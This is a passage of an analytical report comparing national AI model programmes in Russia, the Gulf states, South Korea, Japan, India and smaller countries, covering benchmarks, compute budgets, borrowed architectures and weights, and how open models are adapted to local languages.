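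When it announced GigaChat 3.5, Sber also advertised a 69% win rate against OpenAI's GPT-5, with another AI model, MiniMax-M2.7, as the judge. In the model card's Russian comparisons, DeepSeek V3.2 beats GPT-5 about as often as GigaChat does, but in CAISI's tests DeepSeek didn't reach GPT-5's level until the later V4 Pro. The judge's choices therefore probably reflected something other than ability, perhaps tone or fluent Russian.

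DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, which puts GigaChat about seven months behind DeepSeek. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so GigaChat is perhaps a little over a year behind the frontier. Adding the two lags is crude and may understate the gap, because GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is an "instant" model that answers without reasoning at length, and the leading models do much better on hard tasks when they reason. Still, Dubow's figure for 2024 was also more than a year, so Russia seems to have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier without gaining on it.

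### Tests by outsiders

MERA is a public leaderboard for tasks in Russian, with a human baseline of 85.2%. On its page for the preview of GigaChat 3 Ultra, Sber claimed first place there with 68.3%. The stronger 3.1 version has 71.2% but ranks 22nd, according to MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), so many models have since passed Sber's in Russian. The modest ranking is more believable because MERA isn't fully independent of Sber, a founder of the AI Alliance, the industry group that hosts the leaderboard.

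Professors at Skoltech, a technical university in Moscow, tested GigaChat on 500 new computer science questions they had written, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Skoltech's *GigaChat passed a knowledge test in mathematics and computer science* (2026) reports that the model answered 76.9% correctly and earned a grade of 4, or "good". The score is hard to judge without DeepSeek's or GPT-5's result on the same questions.

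### What Yandex's new model knows

Yandex published the weights of Alice AI Foundation on 21 September 2026. The model has 80 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (Открытые системы, 2026) describes it as an experiment on the way to a single reasoning model for Alice.

Yandex compared its base model with the base model of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

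| Subject | Language | Alice AI Foundation | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture (CultCat) | Russian | 86.5% | 80.7% |
| Law (ExpertFactsQA) | Russian | 49.6% | 40.5% |
| Hard factual questions (HardMultiQA) | Russian | 67.9% | 65.4% |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | English | 79.0% | 89.4% |

Yandex wrote the three Russian tests, partly from its own users' questions, so they favor the knowledge it set out to collect. It has published HardMultiQA for others to check. Its work on legal data may also explain the law result. Yandex found that when a base model was asked for an article of a Russian statute by number, it got the text right only 6% of the time. The company then gathered the legal codes, removed repealed provisions and generated practical questions about the rest, which a foreign developer has little reason to do.

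Yandex's commercial claims deserve more caution. The company says that Alice AI LLM Flash, a cheap model for businesses, beats the small American model GPT-5.4 mini in only 56% of comparisons. www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) says in its headline that the model is five times cheaper than Western ones, but the article itself makes that comparison with "previous solutions".

### Borrowed designs and borrowed weights

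Russian state media presented Yandex's language model Alice AI Foundation as a national achievement. RT's *«Яндекс» создал суверенную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation* (2026) called it "sovereign". Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026) relayed a company spokesperson's claim that it contains no foreign third-party components, though whether that is true depends on what counts as a component.

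A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, how information passes between tokens and how the gate picks experts. Developers publish architectures in papers, and anyone may use them. The weights hold what the model has learned in training. A company that copies only an architecture still has to find the text, chips and engineers to train the model, while one that copies the weights gets what the original model learned straight away, along with its gaps and perhaps its political slant.

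Sber describes GigaChat 3 Ultra as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on its own text. The parts of the architecture it borrowed include the mixture-of-experts layout, a way of compressing the model's record of earlier text to save memory, and a way of predicting several tokens at once. GigaChat 3.5 adds a form of attention that needs less compute, which Alibaba has also used. Dubow wrote that DeepSeek's code "forms the basis" for an earlier GigaChat, which is easy to misread as saying that Sber reused DeepSeek's trained weights. Sber's and DeepSeek's models differ in size, and Sber has published checkpoints from the training of 3.5, which outsiders can inspect for signs of copying.

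Yandex has both adapted a Chinese model and trained its own from scratch. It started Alice AI LLM, its October 2025 flagship, from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and trained it on several trillion more tokens. It trained Alice AI Foundation from randomly initialized weights on 17.5 trillion tokens. The claim of independence is therefore correct for that model's weights but not for its design, which takes its main attention method from Moonshot and its method of balancing experts from DeepSeek. The model also relies indirectly on Qwen, because Yandex used the Qwen-based model to help choose legal documents for its training.

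A model called "domestic" may be adapted from a foreign one. The AI Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin* (2026) promotes T-Bank's T-Pro as a way to avoid relying on foreign models, but *GigaChat Family* lists an earlier T-Pro among Russian adaptations of foreign models such as Qwen and Mistral.

### How much compute Russia has

Hard figures are rare, and Yandex has not disclosed what its new model cost. In 2022 it released YaLM-100B. According to the cloud provider immers.cloud, training that model took 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 1.25 million chip-hours. South Korea's A.X K1 later took around two million chip-hours on much faster chips.

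Sber's entry on MERA lists 32 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia began shipping the H100 after the export controls of 2022, so Sber is either still obtaining advanced chips or renting them. Thirty-two are enough to run a model of 702 billion parameters but far too few to train one, so Sber must have access to many more. It also trained GigaChat 3.5 in an 8-bit number format that the H100 supports in hardware and the older A100 doesn't, which suggests its training cluster has newer chips too.

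Yandex's report suggests that the company had a limited budget. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training Alice AI Foundation took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixth of the figure for A.X K1 and a thirtieth of that for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Yandex decided against running its best text filter over the whole corpus because that would have taken more than 200,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices used earlier for A.X K1, this would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Yandex also rewrote only about 30% of its factual web pages, citing cost. A company at the frontier would probably have spent sums like these, although any sensible engineer avoids waste.

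### What Russian customers use

Russian businesses use Chinese models as well as domestic ones, which still lag behind. On Yandex's cloud platform, the company's own models handled 54% of tokens in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, which cites the newspaper Kommersant. Qwen handled 21.2%, DeepSeek 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 7.5%. Use of Chinese models on the platform had grown more than fivefold in a year. On a competing cloud owned by the telecoms company MTS, use of Chinese models was 11 times as high in those six months as in the whole of 2025. People in the industry attribute the growth to lower prices at comparable quality. Chinese models are also easier to pay for under sanctions.

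These figures leave out people who talk to Alice or GigaChat at home, and a company's models are likely to do better on its own platform than elsewhere. The 54% also overstates Russia's independence, since Yandex's models in that period included the one it had built on Qwen. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but Russian companies can still run the weights it has published, which is how GPT-OSS could reach 7.5%.

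## What have the Gulf states, South Korea and Japan built?

The Gulf states, South Korea and Japan can legally buy the advanced American chips that Russia can't, and their governments have money to spend on them. Their models are still well behind China's. In August and September 2026, the two strongest, South Korea's Motif 3 and the Emirati K2 Horizon, each scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored 57 in July. Artificial Analysis considered it comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Fable 5.

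### Falcon and Jais

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi government institute, trains its Falcon models from scratch. Falcon H1 Arabic, launched in January 2026, comes in three sizes from 3 billion to 34 billion parameters. It combines a transformer, the standard design, with Mamba layers. The transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. The Mamba layers keep a fixed-size running summary of earlier text, which takes less computation but can lose details. The combined design can handle up to 256,000 tokens at once, enough for a full legal contract, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*.

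TII says the largest version beats Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models on Arabic tasks. That is a good result for a model half their size. But both rivals date from 2024, and Alibaba had already released a newer generation. Someone choosing an Arabic chatbot would learn more from a comparison with a 2026 model from Anthropic or DeepSeek.

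In October, TII added a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, the newspaper Al-Ittihad reported. Dialects are much rarer than formal Arabic in written text, so a small local model could plausibly beat a large foreign one at handling them. Jais 2, another Emirati model family, is also built mainly for Arabic. Its developers trained it from scratch too, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

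### How K2 Think moved off a Chinese base

The K2 models come from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi. The original K2, from 2024, has 65 billion parameters and was trained from scratch. LLM360, the open-model project behind it, lists English as its only language and reports that it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which is little by current standards.

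The university instead built its first reasoning model, K2-Think, on a Chinese base, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. According to *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the team chose that base because nobody had yet tuned it for reasoning, so any improvement would come from their own methods. They also wanted to learn how best to extend the university's in-house models.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen on an existing collection of worked solutions distilled from another model, which raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to about 79%. The team then used reinforcement learning on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program can check. This added only about 5% on the same competition, whereas the same training added nearly 40% when the team applied it directly to Qwen. Most of K2-Think's skill at mathematics therefore came from Qwen and the distilled solutions.

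The finished system also uses two outside models when it answers questions. One writes a plan for each question, K2-Think produces three answers, and the other picks the best. The claim that a 32-billion-parameter model reached "frontier performance" in mathematics leaves out these two models, since the 32 billion figure counts only K2-Think's parameters.

*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes the new base model the university trained next. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens, with a tokenizer designed to split both English and Arabic efficiently. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times as many as South Korea's A.X K1 and about half as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the run was as efficient as A.X K1's, renting the chips would have cost roughly $7 million to $21 million.

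In January 2026, the university released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model built on this base. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the model "fully sovereign" because the university chose all the training data and ran every stage of training. Some of the data has foreign origins, though this gives no foreign company any control over the finished model. The pre-training text includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers that a model from the French company Mistral generated from web documents, and some of the later science questions come from a collection published by Nvidia.

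Artificial Analysis found that the extra reasoning training raised the new base's score by four points. The model also made up answers less often when it lacked the facts, and its hallucination rate fell from 89% to 52%. Its score on reasoning over long documents rose from 33% to 53%. MBZUAI acknowledged that it had not yet tuned the model to use tools, which agents need to carry out tasks.

### K2 Horizon beside current models

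MBZUAI (2026) launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models, on 3 September. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and can run on a watch. The largest has 375 billion and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The predecessor, which may have been K2 Think V2, would have scored 17.

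The university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) compared its largest model with several others, and took most of the other models' scores from Artificial Analysis. The Chinese and American models below are Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.

| Skill | Test | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work | GDPVal-AA (rating) | 1,441 | 1,498 | 1,584 |
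| Agent work | tau3-Banking | 34.0% | 34.6% | 37.3% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2% | 77.9% | 80.5% |
| Coding | SciCode | 42.7% | 50.5% | 53.6% |
| Reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0% | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | 87.3% | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| Reasoning | CritPt (research physics) | 8.6% | 20.9% | 16.9% |
| Long documents | AA-LCR | 76.0% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Factual recall | AA-Omniscience | 23.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |

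IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the model page these figures come from, advertises "frontier-class agentic performance". K2 Horizon comes close to that level on the banking test, which measures tool use. In coding it is about eight points behind China's GLM-5.2 and ten or eleven behind the American model, and it solves less than half as many of the physics problems as GLM-5.2. None of the tests on the page measures ability in Arabic.

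Neither comparison model was the best available. In July, Artificial Analysis rated Kimi K3 at 1,668 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 on GDPVal-AA, which tests models on realistic professional tasks. By the formula used for chess ratings, Kimi K3 would beat K2 Horizon about 79% of the time and Fable 5 would beat K2 Horizon about 86% of the time.

Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, and its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* now gives the model 31 points, 24 below Kimi K3.1 Pro's October score and 27 below Claude Opus 5.5's. The versions of the index may differ slightly, however.

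### Saudi Arabia's ALLaM

The Saudi government's data and AI authority developed the first ALLaM models, which work in Arabic and English. It built most of them in 2024 by adding Arabic vocabulary to Meta's Llama 2 and training it further on text in both languages, but it trained one 7-billion-parameter version from scratch. Humain, a company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, now runs a chatbot on a 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model. According to Middle East AI News, Humain will also build Arabic models with the Canadian company Cohere.

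Smaller Gulf states have programmes too. Qatar plans to launch Fanar 3.0 in December 2026, and Oman is expanding its national model, Mu'een.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea chose to make its companies compete. The government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It picked five teams, each led by one of the following: the cloud arm of the internet company Naver, the AI arm of the games company NC, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The state gives the teams computing power, and they must pass repeated evaluations to stay in the project.

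The government supplied around 768 Nvidia B200 chips per team in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. An official quoted by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*, put the rental value for the second half at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team. Running continuously for half a year, 1,000 chips provide 4.4 million chip-hours. That is about twice what SK Telecom used to pre-train A.X K1, and the B200 is faster than the chip it used. This is plenty for one large model but leaves little for the experiments that use most of the compute at companies such as OpenAI.

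The teams have spent much of their compute on bigger models. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026). LG more than tripled the size of K-EXAONE. The co-head of LG AI Research argues in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전* (박, 2026) that small models alone cannot close the gap with the large American companies.

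### The dispute over Chinese parts

Just before the first evaluation, in January 2026, people disputed whether some entries were really Korean. The head of the start-up Sionic AI accused Upstage of deriving its model, Solar Open, from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, because he had found the two models' normalization parameters, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, strikingly similar. This is weak evidence of copying. Developers usually set these parameters to one at the start of training, and most stay positive, so they can look alike in models trained separately. Upstage presented its training records in public, and its accuser apologized.

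The case against Naver was stronger. The component of its entry that converted images into a form the language model could use contained weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver defended this as an ordinary engineering choice and said the core of the model was its own. The science ministry decided the entry didn't meet its standard of independence.

Naver and NC AI were both eliminated from the contest in January. Naver may well have had a point, since a borrowed image component gives a foreign developer no control over what the chatbot says. But the contest was meant to show that Korean teams could train a complete model themselves, so the ministry's strict rule made sense. In September, the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud for another project, to develop a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*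 (2026).

### Why the highest scorer went out

Motif Technologies, a start-up, joined the contest after the January cuts to fill a vacant place. The ministry eliminated it in August, although its model had by far the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis index. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives all four scores. The last column shows how far each model was behind Kimi K3, the leading Chinese model at the time, which scored 57.

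| Team | Model | Score | Points behind Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 10 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 20 |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 22 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 26 |

None of the four teams was near the 95% target. Motif had 82% of Kimi K3's score, and the three surviving teams had between 54% and 65%. The gaps to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were about the same, and the gap to Fable 5 was larger.

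Motif lost because of how the ministry combined the results. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the highest- and lowest-scoring teams were 4 points apart on benchmarks, 2.4 on expert reviews and 5 on user evaluations. The Artificial Analysis index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on that index gave it only a 4-point advantage in the total, which a poor user evaluation could cancel. Vice science minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and practical application.

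Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but by October only the other three teams remained. Some critics had suspected "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to do well on particular tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorization or overfitting. A panel of 185 members of the public also tested the models, but Ryu said the panel's scores did not change who was eliminated.

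Whether this was a mistake depends on what the project is for. A ministry choosing a model for public services has good reason to care about usability. SK Telecom's model did very well in mathematics and Korean, according to the science ministry, and the company already runs its AI in large commercial services. Upstage's model is built into the web portal Daum. None of the nine tests Artificial Analysis lists for a recent version of its index is dedicated to Korean, Arabic or Japanese. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed limiting such an index to 20–30% of the marks, because otherwise "the national budget is optimized toward a foreign leaderboard". *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) also quotes an industry executive who warns that user ratings can reflect the interface and outside tools as much as the model.

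But the stated goal was to approach the world's best models, and the contest eliminated the team that had come closest. The separate scores for Korean and for usability are too coarse to show how much the country gained in return.

### From a national model to a frontier programme

The South Korean government now doubts that the contest can reach its original goal. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee (2026) reports that officials said the landscape had changed dramatically, particularly after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared. Two finalists are still due in February 2027, but the contest's focus is shifting towards industry and public services.

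South Korea is due to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state investment, which participating companies must match. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of the state's money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data. The ministry will invite applications once parliament passes the budget and choose whom to fund around February, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

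In an interview in 안's *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (2026), Vice Minister Ryu said that the old approach of giving each team about 1,000 chips was not enough to keep up with frontier models. He also called it unrealistic to try to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies. He thought that with matching private investment, South Korea could aim for a model nearly as good as China's best.

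South Korea has money, experienced engineers and legal access to Nvidia's newest chips, but its government is aiming for the level of the Chinese models. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 alone is roughly 14 times the South Korean government's planned investment. If American rules delayed a new frontier model, a Korean company would therefore be unlikely to release an equivalent soon.

Korean academics disagree about whether two programmes make sense. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University points out that the contest also began as an attempt to build a frontier model. He said that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" and wants the government to define its new goal first.

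### Japan's GENIAC scheme

Japan funds many developers at once instead of eliminating them in rounds. Its economy ministry started GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in 2024 to help companies and research groups pay for the compute to train models.

Some of the early recipients trained large models from scratch. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, built a 100-billion-parameter version of its PLaMo model through a subsidiary, and Stockmark, which makes business software, built a model of the same size. The National Institute of Informatics trained a public research model with 172 billion parameters. Others adapted foreign models. The AI company ABEJA, for example, started from Mistral's Mixtral and later from Qwen. The telecoms companies NTT and SoftBank also develop their own models, tsuzumi and Sarashina.

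PLaMo's developers reported in 2024 that it was competitive with GPT-4 on Japanese tasks, but GPT-4 was already a year and a half old. In August, South Korea's science ministry said that Motif 3 had the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China on the Artificial Analysis index, which measures general ability. Any Japanese model on the index at the time therefore scored no higher than Motif 3's 47, at least ten points below Kimi K3 and further below Fable 5. Spreading money across many teams could still produce useful specialized models, such as ones for Japanese business documents, though the index would barely reflect their strengths.

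### What Counterpoint's index measures

The Gulf looks much stronger in a July 2026 ranking by the research firm Counterpoint, published as Einstein's *Middle East Leads Sovereign AI LLM Race in H1 2026*. The ranking covers more than 80 countries and 170 models and puts Falcon H1 first. According to Middle East AI News, it uses four measures: whether the government owns or leads the project, whether the developer built the model from scratch, how well the model covers the local language, and how widely people use it.

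Falcon H1 leads on all four. TII, which the Abu Dhabi government owns, trained the model itself and designed a version for Arabic. The emirate has put it into TAMM, its app for public services. ALLaM, Jais 2 and K2 Think V2 also rank near the top, ahead of models from Russia, South Korea and Japan. Counterpoint finds that 56% of sovereign models are adaptations of existing open ones, close to CNAS's count. It also says that South Korea has committed $1 trillion to sovereign AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with the country's $3.5 billion flagship programme unless it includes private investment over many years.

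Counterpoint's index is useful to a government that worries about losing access to foreign AI. But none of its four measures tests reasoning, coding or agent work, so a weak model can rank very high. K2 Think V2 is near the top, yet it apparently scored only 17 on the Artificial Analysis index. The lowest-scoring of the four Korean models in August, which is newer than K2 Think V2, scored 31.

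## What have India and countries with smaller budgets built?

India's government is backing 20 domestic models on a five-year budget of a little over $1 billion, about 2% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. The best known, Sarvam 105B, scored well below free models of a similar size when Artificial Analysis tested it in April. Countries with less money mostly adapt someone else's open weights to their own languages. That costs far less, and it can produce the best model available for a language that the big developers have neglected.

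### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.72 billion. The mission mainly gives developers cheap computing. Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) puts the pool at more than 38,000 chips, which Indian start-ups and researchers can rent for about ₹65 (70 cents) an hour. That is less than half the commercial rate for a recent Nvidia chip. Private companies supply the hardware. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 winning bidders, with chips from makers including Nvidia, AMD and Google. India also agreed an infrastructure deal with the United Arab Emirates in 2026.

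It is hard to tell how much computing has reached developers. The IT minister told parliament in July that the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). That would be enough for fewer than five training runs the size of South Korea's A.X K1. But *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, 2026) cites a count by the news site ThePrint of ₹12.75 billion in compute subsidies committed by early October. Dividing the subsidies by the approved hours gives about ₹1,370 ($15) per chip-hour, at least five times the full commercial price. Unless approvals grew several-fold over the summer, the two figures probably measure different things.

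Twelve companies are building the 20 models, of which 12 are large and eight are small models for particular fields. Several of the companies had released something by November. BharatGen makes multilingual models. Soket's EKA-1, meant for mathematics and coding, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026) reports that ZenteiQ's Dhr models have 2 billion and 5 billion parameters and can run on a phone without an internet connection. Five more companies, including Tech Mahindra and Fractal, expect to release their models over the next 12 to 15 months.

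Dhr works in English and ten Indian languages, and Soket claims that EKA-1 covers more than 100 Indian and international languages. Sarvam AI's documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, lists ten Indian languages, but the model card for the same model, *sarvam 105b fp8*, lists 22. India has 22 officially scheduled languages, so the larger number has more political appeal.

The government may soon create a captive market for these models. Officials told Business Standard that departments in critical sectors such as defence could be asked to avoid foreign frontier models completely (*Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). One official said some domestic models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the leading models' capacity.

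### How good is Sarvam 105B?

Independent scores make the 80% claim hard to believe as a statement about general ability. Sarvam AI trained two models from scratch on the mission's chips and published their weights. The larger has 106 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave it 18 points on the Intelligence Index, against 27 for Mistral Small 4 and 33 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, both also open-weight models. Sarvam's score was 55% of GPT-OSS-120B's, and GPT-OSS-120B was itself well short of the frontier by then.

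The details are more mixed. The table compares it with Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air and with INTELLECT-3, from the American start-up Prime Intellect.

| Measure | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 18 | 23 | 22 |
| Agentic index | 25 | 21 | 20 |
| TerminalBench Hard | 1.5% | 20.5% | 9.1% |

Sarvam's model was better than both at multi-step tasks, but it failed almost every problem in TerminalBench Hard, which tests coding and command-line work. It also tended to guess when it lacked the facts.

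Sarvam AI reports much better results of its own, with 88% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and a 90% win rate in head-to-head comparisons in Indian languages. Part of the gap may come from newer weights, which Sarvam introduced after the April test. The win rate could well reflect a real strength that the Intelligence Index missed, because the index has no test dedicated to Indian languages. But a win rate can also reflect the judge's preferences, as GigaChat's probably did.

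The model was fairly cheap to train. By the usual rule of thumb, training on 12 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, a third of A.X K1's total. If the run was as efficient as A.X K1's, renting the chips would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million commercially and about $500,000 at the mission's price. In August, 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026) reported that Sarvam planned a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, within six months.

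### Should India train models or build applications?

Some Indian critics think the mission is spending on the wrong thing. Sahdev objects to the chip subsidy. Compute takes over 40% of the budget, but the price of reaching any given level of AI ability falls every year whatever India does, so the subsidy only gets India there a few years sooner. By contrast, nobody abroad has much reason to collect text and speech in India's smaller languages. He is right about a fixed level of ability, but the frontier keeps advancing, and staying a constant distance behind it takes more compute each year.

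Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object to the government choosing which companies to favor. By ThePrint's count, 16 approvals for companies building foundation models accounted for 83% of the committed compute subsidies, while researchers, students and fellows got 0.8%. As one result, few Indian start-ups work on AI security or testing, where the two writers see plenty of demand.

India's case for training its own models is partly economic. In *India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, Palit and Kaur (2026) warn that cheap models like DeepSeek's could displace the low-cost services on which India's IT industry depends. A country that only consumes foreign models would have little control over that change. But they note that India spends just 0.6% of GDP on research and imports nearly all its AI chips. They recommend that India combine building models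 with adapting existing ones, collaborate on open-source work, and move gradually instead of trying to copy the American or Chinese approach.

In November, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs other developers' open-weight models as well as its own on chips in India. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemma alongside Sarvam 105B. That same week, co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that foreign models could turn India into a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reports that the launch caused an online backlash.

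The government saw no misuse of its support. It considers the subsidy to be for developing Indian models and Sarvam's commercial services to be separate, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam says it bought the platform's chips with private money. The state has a direct interest in the company's success because it plans to take a shareholding in return for the subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

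Hosting Chinese weights in India still keeps data in the country and protects against losing access. But customers can now choose between Sarvam 105B and much stronger models through one interface. If they mostly choose DeepSeek, demand for an Indian general-purpose model is weaker than the mission assumed.

### How to adapt a model to a small language

Adapting an open-weight model begins with the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokeniser gets its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together in a sample of text. Most of that sample is usually English, so "Hello" becomes one token. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते takes 18 bytes, and a tokeniser built without Hindi text could split it into as many as 18 tokens.

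This matters because users pay by the token and a model can only process a limited number at once. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes one remedy from Chariot, another company in the mission. Chariot maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters, so that similar words in different languages have similar encodings. On Indian text, this needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokeniser. At that ratio, a document that filled a model's 128,000-token window would need only about 51,000 tokens. Chariot also reports 5% to 8% better performance in Indian languages for the same compute.

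Chariot could design its tokeniser freely because it trained from scratch. To improve the tokeniser of an existing model, a team has to add new tokens to the old vocabulary. These tokens have no trained values, so the team gives each one a sensible starting value, such as the average of the pieces it replaces, and further training then adjusts it. Many teams instead keep the original tokeniser and accept that it splits text into more tokens, which takes more computation.

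The team then does continued pre-training, which resumes the original pre-training with local text but for much less time. The model can already reason and has a good deal of information about the world, so it mostly has to learn new ways of expressing it. Training only on local text would damage the model's English and coding, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, so the team usually mixes in some English text and code.

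Finally, the team trains the model on local instructions paired with good answers. Translating English examples is cheap, but the results tend to be stilted and to cover American topics, such as US tax forms. Examples from native speakers are better. Sarvam, for instance, trains on Indian languages written in Latin letters and on sentences that mix these languages with English, because many Indians type that way.

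Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training one from scratch. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with about 200 billion tokens, 2.5% of the 8 trillion Google used to train it. By the rule of thumb, this took around 10²² operations. At A.X K1's efficiency, that would take 10,000 chip-hours and cost $15,000 to $30,000. Collecting the text and paying people to write and check examples probably cost far more.

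A small adapted model can beat a large general one when the large one is weak in the language itself. That advantage shrinks as frontier developers add more text in the language, because their models are better at everything else. The adapted model still has roughly the reasoning ability of the model it started from, so the team must repeat the work on a newer base to keep up. The advantage lasts longer when it comes from knowledge that never reached the web or from political choices. For example, ChatGPT's use of "Sea of Japan" where Seoul prefers "East Sea" has nothing to do with how much Korean text it was trained on.

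### Five smaller projects

AI Singapore's SEA-LION models cover the main languages of Southeast Asia. A national programme with a budget of S$70 million (about US$52 million) pays for them, as well as for speech research and training. The team trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, then switched to adapting Llama, Gemma and Qwen. On AI Singapore's own tests of Southeast Asian languages, the adapted models have generally scored higher than the originals. SEA-LION's most important users may be other developers. For example, the Indonesian companies Indosat and GoTo used it as the base for early versions of Sahabat-AI, a model for Indonesian and local languages such as Javanese.

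Pakistan's Buraq is at a much earlier stage. The government is still building it for Urdu and regional languages and buying the computers to run it, so it has no users or test results yet. The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026) reports a speech in which the IT minister named neither a budget nor a base model. She spent more of the speech on digital identity, payments and data exchange than on Buraq, and argued that AI should be the last layer a government adds.

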